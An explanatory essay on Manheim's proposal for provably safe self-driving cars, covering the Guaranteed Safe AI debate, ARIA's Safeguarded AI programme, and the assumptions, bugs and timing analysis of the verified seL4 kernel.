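# Provably safe autonomous vehicles: combining a verified kernel, formal driving rules and sensor failure rates

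## The proposal and the kind of guarantee it offers

Developers of self-driving cars base their safety arguments mostly on experience. They drive many miles, on roads and in simulation, and count what goes wrong. A provably safe autonomous vehicle would also come with a limit on its risk of causing a crash, which engineers would derive from mathematical proofs about its software and measured failure rates for its hardware. The idea draws on decades of proofs about operating systems and chips, and on newer attempts to write the rules of careful driving as equations.

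David Manheim combined these pieces in September 2024 in *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]*, a post on the online forum LessWrong. The lowest layer of the proposed car is a microkernel, the smallest part of an operating system that runs with full hardware privilege. Programmers have already verified such kernels (seL4 is the main example), and Manheim relies on their proofs that certain faults cannot occur, including buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory, and deadlocks, in which processes wait on each other forever. The kernel also provides a worst-case execution time, a proved upper limit on how long a piece of code can take on given hardware. The driving software runs on top of the kernel and follows Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of mathematical driving rules from the company Mobileye, meant to ensure that a compliant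 car never causes a collision. For the sensors, engineers instead measure failure rates, build in error detection and redundancy, and calculate a low probability that the car misses another vehicle or a person.

Manheim concludes that a system has "provably bounded risk" if the code on the kernel provably follows the driving rules whenever the sensor data are correct, and if engineers know how often the data are incorrect. The reasoning is that if correct data always lead the car to follow the rules, and following the rules never causes a crash, then any crash the car causes must come from incorrect data or a false assumption in the proofs.

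Manheim concedes that the proposal would add proof to "a largely solved problem". The car is a worked example meant for critics who hold that proof is useless once a system has to deal with the physical world and other people.

### One braking decision

When a van brakes hard in front of an autonomous car travelling at 50 km/h, the car's sensors (cameras, radar and perhaps lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses) register a changed image and echoes that return sooner. Perception software turns these signals into a list of objects, including a van 20 metres ahead that is slowing. Prediction software estimates where the van will be over the next few seconds. The planner compares the options and selects one, here braking in lane. Control software converts the plan into a brake command, say 60 per cent of full pressure, and keeps correcting it. The brakes then grip the discs, and the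 tyres slow the car if there is enough friction with the road.

The kernel runs underneath all the software in this chain and contains no information about vans. It keeps a fault in an unrelated program, such as the entertainment system, from overwriting the planner's memory, and its timing limits help engineers show that the control code runs on schedule.

The driving rules constrain the planner's choice by fixing how much room the car must keep and when it must start to brake. They also constrain the earlier stages. The rules include a response time, ρ, for the delay between the situation becoming dangerous and the car starting to brake, and every stage uses part of that time. At 50 km/h the car covers about 14 metres a second, so with a ρ of half a second it travels about 7 metres before it starts to brake.

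Manheim relies on ordinary reliability engineering for the failure rates of the sensors and the brakes. Perception is harder to treat this way, because a camera can work perfectly while the software behind it misclassifies the van as sky. That software is usually a neural network, a program that learns its behaviour from examples. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) list perception, prediction, planning and control as steps in which developers use such networks. They accept that engineers may be unable to define correct object detection formally, but they think one can still formalise safety for the vehicle as a whole. Manheim proposes to estimate a failure rate for perception that builds on the sensors' failure rate. For the driving itself, one option in the post is a gate, a simple checked component that blocks or replaces unsafe commands from the network.

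### Proof, specification and assumption

Formal verification is a machine-checked mathematical proof that a system, as modelled, meets a written specification, which is a precise statement of what the system must do. For example, suppose every brake request passes through a limiter before reaching the brakes. The limiter returns 100 if the request is above 100, 0 if it is below 0, and otherwise the request unchanged. Its specification is that the output always lies between 0 and 100. Proving this for each of the three cases covers every possible request, whereas a tester could try only some of them, perhaps a few million.

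However, the proof does not cover one realistic case. The usual computer format for decimal numbers includes a special value meaning "not a number", which results from operations such as dividing zero by zero. Checking whether this value is above 100 or below 0 always gives the answer no, so the limiter passes it on unchanged and the brakes receive a meaningless command. The proof is correct, but it assumes that every request is a number, and the guarantee holds only when the proof's assumptions are true. The proof also assumes that the processor compares numbers correctly and that no other program overwrites the limiter's memory. A good reason to start from a verified kernel is that it can turn the assumption about memory into a theorem, although that theorem has assumptions of its own.

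Specifications go wrong too. A program that returned 0 whatever the request would satisfy the one above, and the car would have no brakes.

A measured failure rate is a different kind of knowledge. In Dalrymple and colleagues' simplest example, if a car drives a million miles without its test driver having to intervene, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles on the same kind of roads. This slightly overstates the confidence the test supports, because a car that fails once per million miles on average still has a 37 per cent chance of driving a million miles without a failure. At 95 per cent confidence, the upper limit is about three failures per million miles. The inference doesn't require understanding how the car works, and it covers causes of failure that no engineer thought of. But it holds only while conditions stay as they were in the test. Dalrymple and colleagues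 mention that human drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they are used to them, in which case the measured rate would no longer apply.

A proof, by contrast, covers every case inside its model, including ones that would occur once in a billion miles, but it doesn't show how often the world departs from the model. Manheim's proposal needs both proof and measurement, because the proof's guarantee applies only when the sensor data are correct, and how often they are correct has to be measured.

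### Causing a crash and having one

The bound would apply to at-fault crashes, meaning those caused by the car's own breach of the driving rules. Manheim has in mind the defensive driver, whom people call safe even though someone else may still run into them. If a lorry hits a self-driving car from behind at a red light, the collision enters the accident statistics but does not count against the bound, because the car did not cause it.

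The original post was unclear about this. Manheim first wrote that if all cars follow the rules, they will only "have" accidents when their sensors are wrong. After a commenter named Oliver called that an obvious falsehood, Manheim changed "have" to "cause" and added exceptions for pedestrians who jump out in front of the car away from a crossing, for other illegal acts, and for meteors and lightning. Oliver was still not satisfied. He doubted that either of them cared about responsibility for its own sake, and he thought the post had glossed over the hard part, getting from a toy world where the proof holds to real roads.

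Manheim argues in part that demanding no harm at all is absurd, because only a system with enough power to control everybody else could meet that demand. That seems right, since no car can stop for a person who steps out a metre ahead of it. But the answer depends heavily on the word "cause", which another commenter showed is hard to apply in some cases. If someone pours oil on the road and a car slides off, the saboteur is plainly at fault. Fault is less clear if the oil came from a truck that tipped over by accident, or if the car slid on ice that the city could have cleared and salted but did not. Courts argue over such cases after the event, but a formal driving rule has to settle them beforehand by defining which behaviour counts as reasonable.

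A manufacturer could therefore prove a very low bound, and its cars could still be in a fair number of collisions. Comparing the bound with human crash figures that count every collision would make the cars look safer than they are.

### The argument over guaranteed safety

The post joined an existing dispute about how far proofs can make AI systems safe. The physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro took the boldest position. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), they called mathematical proof humanity's most powerful tool for controlling very capable AI, because no system, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible. They proposed hardware that runs only "proof-carrying code", programs that come with a checkable proof of their compliance. They did not expect these programs to be neural networks, because they thought the inner workings of neural networks were too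 messy to verify. They also claimed that physical, digital and social systems "can be precisely modeled as formal systems", a sentence critics have since quoted against them.

Dalrymple and colleagues, a larger group that included both of them, named the approach Guaranteed Safe AI and formulated it more carefully. It has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, including uncertainty. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier supplies auditable evidence that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. This evidence may be a proof that it does, a proved upper limit on the probability of a violation, or an estimate that approaches such a limit as computing time grows. The group grades verifiers from level 0, with no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, with a proof short enough for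 people to read and check, and holds that strong guarantees need level 8 or above.

One of the proposal's examples is a self-driving car. Its specification is a "rulebook", a set of rules with an ordering among them. The world model is a set of driving scenarios that includes the weather, the time of day, the behaviour of other road users and the rest of the car's machinery. During the drive, monitors check whether the car is still within its operating domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and traffic for which its designers built the automation. If the car leaves that domain, a backup system takes over and maintains a smaller core specification.

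Manheim's car fits this framework fairly well. RSS is the specification. The world model consists of the physics of braking and assumptions about other road users, and it includes sensor failure rates as uncertainty. The post has much less on monitors and backups.

Dickson (2024) argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. This objection, published on 20 August 2024, a few weeks before Manheim's post, prompted much of the later debate. One of his examples is the Perseverance lander, which touched down on Mars in 2021. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool to show that the onboard software had no internal design errors. Their proof did not cover a defective transistor in the computer, let alone the landing, and software accounts for only about 20 per cent of the failure risk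 of Mars missions, according to one analysis that Dickson cites.

Dickson also picked self-driving cars as the reference case for what formal methods can currently do. Lives depend on these cars and companies have spent heavily on them, yet none came with anything like a formal guarantee that it would not crash. Better models would not be enough either, because predicting the world's behavior also requires data on its initial state, and gathering those data is often the hardest and most expensive part.

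He allowed, however, that the claims would be "much more reasonable" if researchers wanted only rough estimates of failure rates. This matters for the car because Manheim asks for a limit on a probability, not certainty. A limit is still more demanding than a rough estimate, because it must never be too low, whereas an estimate may err in either direction.

A commenter on Dickson's post objected that it conflated the proposal of Dalrymple's group with Tegmark and Omohundro's, and then attacked a version that nobody had put forward. Nora Ammann, a member of Dalrymple's group, wrote the fullest reply, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Ammann grants that every guarantee is about a model and that no model matches the world exactly. On this view, a model must be sound, meaning that everything it implies is true, but it can leave a great deal open. For example, a model that sets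 only an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature can be right without predicting the temperature.

In a car, the counterpart would be a model that leaves out the friction of each patch of road and includes only a minimum deceleration under full braking of 4 metres per second squared. At that deceleration, a car travelling at 50 km/h stops within 24 metres. On dry asphalt it would need about half that distance, so the model is conservative. On ice, the guarantee no longer holds, because the deceleration may be nearer 1 metre per second squared and the car would then need almost 100 metres to stop.

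For such cases, Ammann proposes a monitor that compares incoming data with the model's predictions and switches to a more conservative policy when the two diverge. A University of York page sets out the same requirement for a vehicle in fading visibility or on a worsening road, and adds that the system must also work out how the change affects safe operation. A proof about the software cannot establish whether a monitor can detect ice before the wheels are on it.

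Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated the complaint about imperfect models. They argue that any strategy for making AI safe rests on beliefs about the world which may be wrong, and that writing a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. The calculation can also include doubt about the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a policy that provably meets its specification over n steps will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. A planner that acts ten times a second takes 36,000 steps in an hour, so if ε is one in a million, the guaranteed probability of meeting the specification for that hour is only about 96.5 per cent. To guarantee no more than one violation in a million hours, ε would have to be below about 3 in 100 billion.

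These replies deal well with the complaint that models are never exact, but a narrower version of Dickson's point remains. Someone still has to find out whether the model errs on the safe side and how often it fails to, which for a car requires measurement.

### The programme in 2026

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body, set out to test the scheme in practice through its £59 million *Safeguarded AI* programme. Dalrymple was the programme's first director. The programme's original plan included demonstrations on cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical equipment, as in a car.

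The plan has since changed. In an interview for ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that the most advanced AI models had improved faster than expected, so paying a team to build specialised AI for the programme was no longer worthwhile. The toolkit would expand from assurance for cyber-physical control to include software and hardware verification. ARIA then dropped a planned funding call for cyber-physical applications and made cybersecurity the main focus, but let existing projects finish. Ammann took over as director and Dalrymple became an adviser. Ammann's revised programme thesis of May 2026, in *Safeguarded AI*, moves £18 million into tools and describes timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind verified gatekeepers as less likely than before. The programme ends in late 2027. Cyber-physical systems remain a later ambition,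 and the electronic control units of cars appear in an appendix of possible applications.

ARIA attributes the change to the pace of AI and did not concede that Dickson was right. But its demonstrations now start in software, where both sides agree that proofs work. Even Hatfield-Dodds, whose talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* opposed much of the Guaranteed Safe AI agenda, was "broadly a fan" of using AI to build verified tools, while denying that this could replace work on AI safety. ARIA had looked like a natural sponsor for a whole car with a proved bound, but it no longer does.

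Making proofs easier to produce would help such a car less than one might hope. As AI agents take over the search for proofs, Ammann expects that what people must still trust will mostly be the specifications "and surrounding assumptions", which people will have to audit carefully.

The machine-learning researcher Thomas Dietterich had made a similar point in a 2024 comment on Manheim's post. He recognised the approach as standard safety engineering but doubted that it extends to perception, because nobody can guarantee that a car will recognise things that are new to it. He concluded that safety in an open world cannot be proved. Manheim agreed in general but denied that this undermined the narrow task of designing cars that do not cause accidents. He compared the task to writing code without known technical vulnerabilities, which is worth doing even though it will not stop a fraudster from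 talking an employee out of a password.

Dietterich then suggested renaming the field "provable safety modulo assumptions". "Modulo" is mathematicians' shorthand for "leaving aside". Researchers would state their assumptions openly and measure progress by how much they could reduce them. Manheim liked the idea and added "[Modulo Assumptions]" to the title.

Some assumptions are easy to remove, such as the one in the brake limiter that would be eliminated by adding a line of code to test for the "not a number" value. Engineers can narrow assumptions about grip or pedestrian behavior only by collecting evidence on real roads, and some of those assumptions may not narrow very far.

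## The verified kernel: what is proved and what is assumed

Manheim's car starts from the kernel because a fault there can invalidate every guarantee about the software running on it. The processor runs the kernel in a privileged mode that lets code write to any memory and control any device. It runs ordinary programs in a restricted mode, where each program can reach only the memory that the kernel has assigned to it. If a kernel bug let the entertainment system write to any memory, that system could change the planner's required gap from 20 metres to 2, and a proof about the planner's code would no longer describe what the car does. A kernel crash would also stop the planner.

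Ordinary kernels are too large to be free of such bugs. *seL4* (Heiser, 2026) applies a rule of thumb of one to three bugs per thousand lines of code. Linux has more than 40 million lines, which would mean at least 40,000 bugs, though many are in drivers that a given machine never loads. AI agents run by OpenAI found 948 Linux flaws that let a program gain privileges it should not have, for about $1.21 million in computing charges, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*.

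A microkernel moves most of this code out of privileged mode. File systems, networking and device drivers become ordinary programs, so a crash in the network driver stops only that driver and whatever depends on it. The privileged code shrinks to tens of thousands of lines, which is still enough for serious mistakes. Heiser notes that researchers have found critical vulnerabilities in commercial microkernel systems, including QNX, which runs in more than 275 million cars according to *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (seL4 Foundation, 2026). But a kernel of 10,000 lines is small enough to prove correct, and seL4 was the first kernel with such a proof.

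### Isolation through capabilities

seL4 controls what each program may do through capabilities. A capability is a token that refers to one object, such as a block of memory or a communication channel, and gives its holder certain rights over that object. The kernel stores the tokens, so programs cannot forge them. In a car, the planner would hold a capability to send messages to the brake controller and the entertainment system would not. A hacked entertainment system could still try to send a brake command, but the kernel would refuse it.

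Most other systems keep a list of who may use each object. Heiser argues that these lists leave a gap, because a program that is not on a file's list may still be able to write to the file by asking a more privileged service that is on the list. Under seL4, the service can instead act through a capability that the requester supplies, and a program without access to the file has no such capability to supply.

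The kernel also leaves memory management to programs. When it starts, it gives all the free memory to one initial program, which divides it among the others. To have the kernel create an object, such as a new thread, a program must supply the memory from its own share. The entertainment system therefore can't deprive the planner of memory by making the kernel run out.

These guarantees depend on which capabilities each component gets. If an engineer mistakenly gives the entertainment system write access to the planner's memory, the entertainment system can overwrite the planner even if the kernel is correct. For some configurations, seL4 comes with a verified program that sets up the capabilities at start-up exactly as a written description requires, but someone still has to get that description right.

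### From specification to machine code

The proofs begin with an abstract specification of what each kernel operation does. In this specification, sending a message would deliver it if the sender holds the right capability, return an error to the sender otherwise, and change nothing else. The C code that does this is much more complicated, with pointers, queues and processor registers.

The central proof, functional correctness, shows that the C code behaves as the specification describes "and nothing more", in the words of the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*. The specification allows everything the code can do, so a property that holds for every behaviour in the specification also holds for the code, and engineers can reason about the kernel from the specification alone.

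However, a compiler must translate the C code into machine code before a processor can run it. The compiler that seL4 uses has hundreds of thousands of lines and probably has bugs. C is also ambiguous in places, so the compiler might translate a line in a way that doesn't match its meaning in the proof. A separate tool therefore checks the compiler's output by proving that the machine code does what the C code means in the proof. Where this check is available, the guarantee doesn't depend on the compiler being correct.

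A kernel could still match a bad specification, as with the brake limiter that always returned 0, so the seL4 team also proved three properties of the specification itself. Integrity means that a program cannot change data without authorisation. Availability means that it cannot interfere with other programs' access to resources. Confidentiality means that it cannot learn other programs' information without authorisation. Because of functional correctness, these properties also hold for the code. A crash bound depends mostly on integrity and availability, since a program that only reads the planner's data does not cause a crash.

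The team completed the functional correctness proof on 29 July 2009. It took 11 person-years, not counting work on reusable tools, and used 200,000 lines of proof to verify about 8,500 lines of C. The kernel now has 10,000 to 12,000 lines, and the proofs have grown to well over a million. Heiser argues that conventional development of high-assurance software costs as much and guarantees nothing. But the effort grows with the square of the specification's size, so a specification ten times as large would take about a hundred times the work, or 1,100 person-years. Splitting a system into modules reduces the effort, though a minimal kernel doesn't split well because its functions depend heavily on one another.

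### Faults in the kernel and faults in the programs above it

Manheim relies on the kernel to exclude buffer overflows, arithmetic exceptions (such as dividing by zero) and deadlocks. Functional correctness rules out the first two, because the specification contains no such behaviour. The seL4 Foundation also lists both as excluded errors, along with memory leaks and the use of invalid pointers.

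That list does not include deadlocks. The closest result is in the original paper, Klein (2009), which reports a proof of termination, meaning that every call to the kernel finishes. A call that always finishes cannot wait forever, so the proof also rules out deadlock inside the kernel, at least on the single processor core it covers.

All three faults remain possible in the programs that run on the kernel. A buffer overflow in the planner could delete the van from the planner's own list of objects, and the kernel would only keep the damage from spreading to other programs' memory. A division by zero could halt the brake controller. Two programs could each wait for the other to send a message first, and the kernel would correctly leave both waiting. Manheim's list therefore holds for the kernel but not for the driving software. *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]* makes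 its bound conditional on a separate proof about that software, so the argument still holds, but the kernel contributes less to it than the list might suggest.

The kernel lets engineers verify each program separately, considering only its code and the messages it receives. Heiser's group is building LionsOS, an operating system based on seL4, around this idea. Most of its components have fewer than 500 lines of code, and early trials suggest that automated tools can verify components of that size. One LionsOS Ethernet driver has 569 lines, while the Linux driver for the same hardware has 4,775.

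### What the proofs take as given

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the conditions on which the guarantees depend. Some concern code that the proofs don't cover. About 340 lines of the Arm version are in assembly, the processor's low-level language, and mainly handle entry to and exit from the kernel. Another 1,200 or so lines start the kernel and put it in a consistent initial state. People have reviewed this code carefully, but the current proof assumes it is correct.

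The proofs also assume that the kernel correctly manages the processor's caches, which hold copies of recently used memory for fast access. One cache, the translation lookaside buffer, stores recent translations from the addresses programs use to locations in physical memory. If the kernel changes a translation and the old entry stays in the buffer, a program could keep using memory that the kernel has taken away from it. In the proofs, cache operations have no effect on the kernel's behaviour, which is true if the kernel uses them correctly.

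The proofs also assume that memory behaves in a standard way while the kernel runs. The team justified this by proving a set of conditions that should be enough to ensure it. However, people chose those conditions, and the proof checker cannot detect whether one is missing.

The proof also assumes that the processor works as its manual describes and stays within its rated temperature and voltage. A cosmic ray can flip a bit in memory, and a program can sometimes flip bits by repeatedly reading neighbouring memory, an attack known as Rowhammer. A software proof can't rule out either. Engineers can reduce the risk with error-correcting memory or duplicate processors, and the calculation should include the remaining risk alongside the measured failure rates.

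For a self-driving car, the proofs' most awkward assumption is that devices with direct memory access never overwrite the kernel. Cameras, network adapters and other fast devices often write data straight into memory without going through the processor, so the kernel's checks do not apply to them. A device driver that gives a camera the wrong address could make it write an image over the kernel, so the drivers for such devices need proofs of their own. Many chips have a unit that restricts which memory each device can reach, but no verified seL4 configuration includes it yet.

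Drivers can also be verified, but the proof relies on an accurate model of the device. The verification company Galois verified an Ethernet driver for a deployed seL4 system against a model its engineers built from the manufacturer's datasheet. Researchers at UNSW Sydney point out in the seL4 Foundation's abstracts that datasheets are often wrong or incomplete. They plan to derive the models from circuit designs instead, which works only for hardware whose designs they can access.

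An error in the proof itself is less of a concern, because a small program checks every step and independent checkers can repeat the work. The Foundation advises anyone worried about the proof to look at its assumptions first.

### A crash in a verified configuration

That advice proved right in July 2026, when the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) disclosed a critical bug that could crash the kernel on 32-bit Arm processors. The bug was present in all previous versions and also affected verified configurations.

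To trigger the bug, a program first makes a block of memory available at some address. It then removes the table the processor uses to look up that address, but keeps its capability for the block, which still records the address. Finally, it calls the kernel to perform cache maintenance on the block. The kernel used the recorded address without checking that it was still valid, so the processor raised a fault in kernel code and the system crashed.

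The functional correctness proof did not rule out this bug because it relies on assumptions about cache maintenance. It models the operation as having no effect on the kernel, so the modelled operation cannot crash the kernel. The bug affected configurations without virtual machine support, including one for an older Arm chip that has the most complete set of proofs of any seL4 configuration.

The seL4 Foundation reports no functional correctness defect in verified code since 2009, and it does not count this bug as one. The record is impressive, given that the Foundation has found small defects in every class of code that the proofs leave out. In a moving car, though, this bug would have stopped the planner whether or not it counted against the record.

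Many systems were probably safe in practice, because the two standard toolkits for building fixed systems on seL4 do not give components the capabilities needed to trigger the crash. A component that manages its own memory could obtain them, so the danger depended on how engineers had built the system. Unlike a worn sensor, the bug had no natural failure rate per mile, because it would occur whenever a program took the steps that trigger it, and never otherwise.

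The same release fixed a milder bug that also affected verified Arm configurations. When the kernel switched between programs, it did not properly save and restore one processor register, so one guest operating system could overwrite a value that another was about to read. The proof also assumes that this switching works correctly. A third bug, in an unverified configuration for Intel-type processors, was worse than either because it let a malicious virtual machine and its manager run their own code inside the kernel.

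Later in 2026 the developers audited more of the code outside the proofs and released version 17.0.0. The AI company Anthropic had reported several of the issues fixed in that release, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*. These audits make the assumptions more believable but don't prove them, because they rely on ordinary review and testing.

### Which processors and configurations the proofs cover

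Each seL4 proof applies to a particular configuration of the kernel, built for one type of processor with certain options. The seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* lists the configurations that have proofs, and two proofs completed in 2026 have since extended the list. One established confidentiality on 64-bit Arm. The other covers the mixed-criticality version of the kernel, which limits how much processor time each program can use, and established its functional correctness on RISC-V, an open processor design. The check that the machine code matches the C code exists for 32-bit Arm and 64-bit RISC-V, according to Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project*.

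| Processor and configuration | C code matches specification | Integrity and confidentiality | Machine code matches C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 32-bit Arm, with virtual machines | Yes | No | No |
| 64-bit Arm, with virtual machines | Yes | Yes | No |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit RISC-V, mixed-criticality | Yes | No | No |
| 64-bit Arm, mixed-criticality | In progress | No | No |
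| 64-bit Intel and AMD | Yes, except an optimised message route | No | No |
| Any processor, several cores | In progress | No | No |

The current proof for 64-bit Arm chips shows that the kernel's C code isolates programs from one another. It assumes that the compiler is correct, and it does not cover the version of the kernel with time limits, which the Foundation considers indispensable for automotive uses.

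They would also have to run the kernel on a single core, which may be the hardest restriction to accept because driving computers need several cores to process camera and lidar data in time. seL4 can run on multiple cores, but the proofs don't cover those versions, and serious bugs have been found in them. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 13.0.0 Release* (2024) fixed a bug on multicore Arm chips that let a program crash the kernel through a null pointer, the kind of error that functional correctness excludes.

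Heiser's group is working on a proof for a design that runs a separate copy of the kernel on each core. The copies do not have to take turns accessing shared data, so the reasoning for one core should largely carry over. The design is also faster than the existing multicore version, in which every core waits for a single lock, which can add around 50 per cent to the time critical operations take. Until the proof is complete, a designer could put the safety-critical programs on a single-core chip with a verified kernel and leave perception to a separate computer, but the messages between the two would need their own safety argument.

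### seL4 in NIO's cars and in aircraft

The Chinese carmaker NIO sells cars that run seL4. *seL4 in Software-defined Vehicles* (Qu, 2024) describes how NIO began with two or three engineers in 2021 and expanded the team to about 40. They had to build most of an operating system, including memory management, file storage and networking, because seL4 supplies none of these. The resulting system, SkyOS-M, went into mass production in September 2024 in the L60, a car sold under NIO's ONVO brand. NIO has since added it to other models.

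In October 2024, seL4 ran these cars' body control, which usually covers functions such as lights, locks and windows. It did not run the automated driving. Qu listed autonomous driving, the cockpit and onboard AI as long-term aims, and safety certification of the core services as future work. Heiser's description of SkyOS as "controlling their cars" is broader than this and easy to misread. Qu's figure of more than 600,000 vehicles is also easy to misread, because it counts every car with any part of SkyOS, and most of them were sold before the seL4-based part existed.

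NIO's cars are evidence that a manufacturer can build a product on seL4 and ship it in volume. They provide little evidence about road crashes, because a failed window control seldom causes one.

seL4 has also protected autonomous air vehicles for years. In 2021 the US military research agency DARPA brought an seL4-based drone to the hacker conference DEF CON and invited visitors to steal it by taking over its software. Heiser reports that nobody succeeded. The trial tested seL4's isolation against people who were trying to break it, which ordinary driving never does. But it lasted only as long as the conference, and resistance to hackers does not ensure that a drone avoids collisions.

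### AI and the cost of proof

The gaps in coverage exist largely because proofs have taken so much expert labour, which AI is now quickly reducing. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which small language models, trained on existing seL4 proofs, suggest one proof step at a time. A proof checker tries each suggestion, other tools repair failed steps and discard dead ends, and the search continues from the most promising point. The system proved up to 77.6 per cent of the theorems in a benchmark drawn from seL4, compared with under 10 per cent for an earlier system. Experts who used it needed 71 per cent less effort on average to write proofs.

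People had already stated and proved these theorems. In a new project, much of the work is writing the specification and working out which intermediate theorems to prove.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, verified xv6, a small Unix-like kernel used to teach operating systems. AI agents wrote the proofs. The kernel has 6,657 lines of code and was not designed for verification. The work took 102 days, including developing the method. Even if both authors worked on it throughout, that is well under one person-year, compared with 11 person-years for seL4's first proof. The two figures are not fully comparable, because the seL4 team had far less earlier work to build on.

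The theorem also covers much of what the seL4 proofs assume. It applies to the exact bytes of the compiled kernel, so nobody has to trust the compiler, and to a detailed model of an eight-core RISC-V computer. In every execution of the model from power-on, the kernel's internal data stays consistent and no program can corrupt the kernel's memory. The proof also includes the boot code, the assembly, the translation buffer and direct memory access by the disk. The seL4 Foundation had called bringing such elements into one framework a significant scientific challenge, and the xv6 proof now does this for one kernel.

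During the proof, Kaashoek and Zeldovich found 11 bugs in xv6, some of which would crash the kernel. They also found a bug in the official RISC-V model, which matters more for a car because a proof that reaches down to the hardware depends on an accurate description of it. Their own model includes a disk and simple text connections but no cameras or radar. It also assumes that cores see each other's memory writes with less reordering than the standard RISC-V rules allow.

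The authors planned the proof, helped design its intermediate specifications, and wrote instructions for the agents that were about three times as long as their paper. A checker verified the 1.6 million lines of proof, so the authors didn't have to read them, but they did have to make sure that the final theorem meant what they intended.

The theorem does not establish confidentiality. A limitation that would be much more serious in a car is that the theorem restricts what the system may do without requiring it to do anything, so a kernel that stopped responding forever would satisfy it. The evidence that the kernel does respond comes from running xv6. A brake controller needs a proof that the kernel will respond within a fixed time.

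## Running driving software on the kernel: deadlines and system calls

Functional correctness does not cover timing, because seL4's specification describes what each system call (a program's request to the kernel) does but not how long it takes. A kernel that took a minute to deliver a brake command could still match the specification. Manheim's car has to meet deadlines, because the driving rules assume that it starts to brake within the response time ρ. The kernel and each program in the braking chain therefore need their own worst-case execution times (WCETs).

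How long the kernel takes matters because seL4 runs with interrupts switched off. If radar data arrive while the kernel is handling a request from the entertainment system, the braking program has to wait until the kernel finishes the request or reaches a preemption point, a place in its code where it checks for waiting interrupts and can pause the request.

### How engineers bound execution time

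Testing only gives the longest running time observed. To find an upper limit, engineers analyse the compiled program rather than the source code, because a compiler may rearrange loops and branches. They first extract the program's control-flow graph, a map of the blocks of instructions and the possible jumps between them.

Suppose a small program spends 10 cycles (ticks of the processor's clock) on set-up. If a warning flag is on, it then spends 400 cycles calculating a brake command. If the flag is off, it spends 50 cycles on a routine check instead. Next, it reads waiting messages in a loop that takes 30 cycles per pass. Finally, it spends 50 cycles sending the command if the flag is on, or 600 cycles writing a log if it is off.

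The loop needs a limit on its number of iterations. If the queue holds at most eight messages, the loop takes at most 240 cycles, and the longest route through the graph takes 10 + 400 + 240 + 600 = 1,250 cycles. But the program cannot follow this route, because the flag would have to be on at the first test and off at the second. The longest feasible route has the flag off throughout and takes 900 cycles.

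A real program has far too many routes to list. Tools therefore turn the search into an integer linear program, a standard optimisation problem in whole numbers, in which each variable counts how often a block runs. Here a and b stand for the first pair of branches, c and d for the second pair, and n for the passes through the loop. The tool maximises

10 + 400a + 50b + 30n + 50c + 600d

subject to a + b = 1, c + d = 1, n ≤ 8 and a + d ≤ 1. The last condition removes the infeasible route, and the answer is 900.

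The cycle counts must also be safe limits, which requires the worst-case latency of every instruction and a model of the caches. The Arm chip in the early seL4 analysis discarded cache entries at random, so the researchers had to treat the cache as a quarter of its real size. The bound was about four times the worst time they measured, according to Trustworthy Systems' *WCET*. The true worst case is probably much closer to the measurement, but nobody has proved that.

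### How seL4 lost its timing guarantee

Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, completed the first sound worst-case execution time (WCET) analysis of a kernel with memory protection in 2011. Most earlier sound analyses covered programs of a few hundred lines, while seL4 had about 10,000. The researchers worked out by hand how many times each loop could run and which paths through the code were impossible, so they could have made mistakes.

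By 2017 researchers could prove most of this. Compiled code omits information that the analysis needs, such as whether two pointers can refer to the same memory. A tool that used only the compiled code found iteration limits for 48 of the kernel's 69 bounded loops. In *High-Assurance Timing Analysis for a High-Assurance Real-Time OS*, Sewell, Kam and Heiser also used facts about the C code from the correctness proof. They carried these facts over to the machine code with the tool that checks the compiler's output. After they added 23 assertions to the source, the analysis found all 69 limits.

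The resulting bound depended heavily on which system calls programs could make. In a static system, where programs cannot create or delete kernel objects after start-up, the bound was 532,000 cycles, or 1 millisecond on the 532 MHz chip. Removing infeasible routes had more than halved the first estimate. With all system calls available, the bound was 6.3 million cycles, about 12 milliseconds. Even that figure assumed preemption points that the verified kernel did not yet have in three operations for cancelling messages.

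Adding a preemption point to verified code takes a lot of work. One such change, which lets the kernel pause while it clears memory for new objects, added 62 lines of C and removed 56. The proofs needed about 20,000 lines of changes, which took an experienced engineer nine weeks.

None of these bounds applies to the current kernel. In *Resurrecting seL4’s WCET Analysis*, Sillitoe, Basit and colleagues (2026) write that seL4 "lost any hard real-time guarantees", meaning guarantees that a deadline is never missed. They date the loss to around 2017. The analysis tool no longer had a maintainer, and Arm had stopped publishing instruction latencies, though it later resumed for its simpler processors. seL4 also moved to 64-bit chips and gained a new scheduler. Sillitoe and colleagues describe the original analysis as "completely meaningless" after these changes.

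Manheim had good reason to think otherwise. In May 2024, four months before his post, the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 whitepaper* still described all operations of a suitably configured kernel as bounded in time, "and the bound is known". In March, Heiser (2026) likewise called seL4 the only protected-mode kernel known to have a sound timing analysis. That is historically fair, but no valid bound existed for the kernel that a carmaker would use today. Heiser also co-authored the July 2026 paper that explains why the bound was lost.

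### The new analysis on RISC-V

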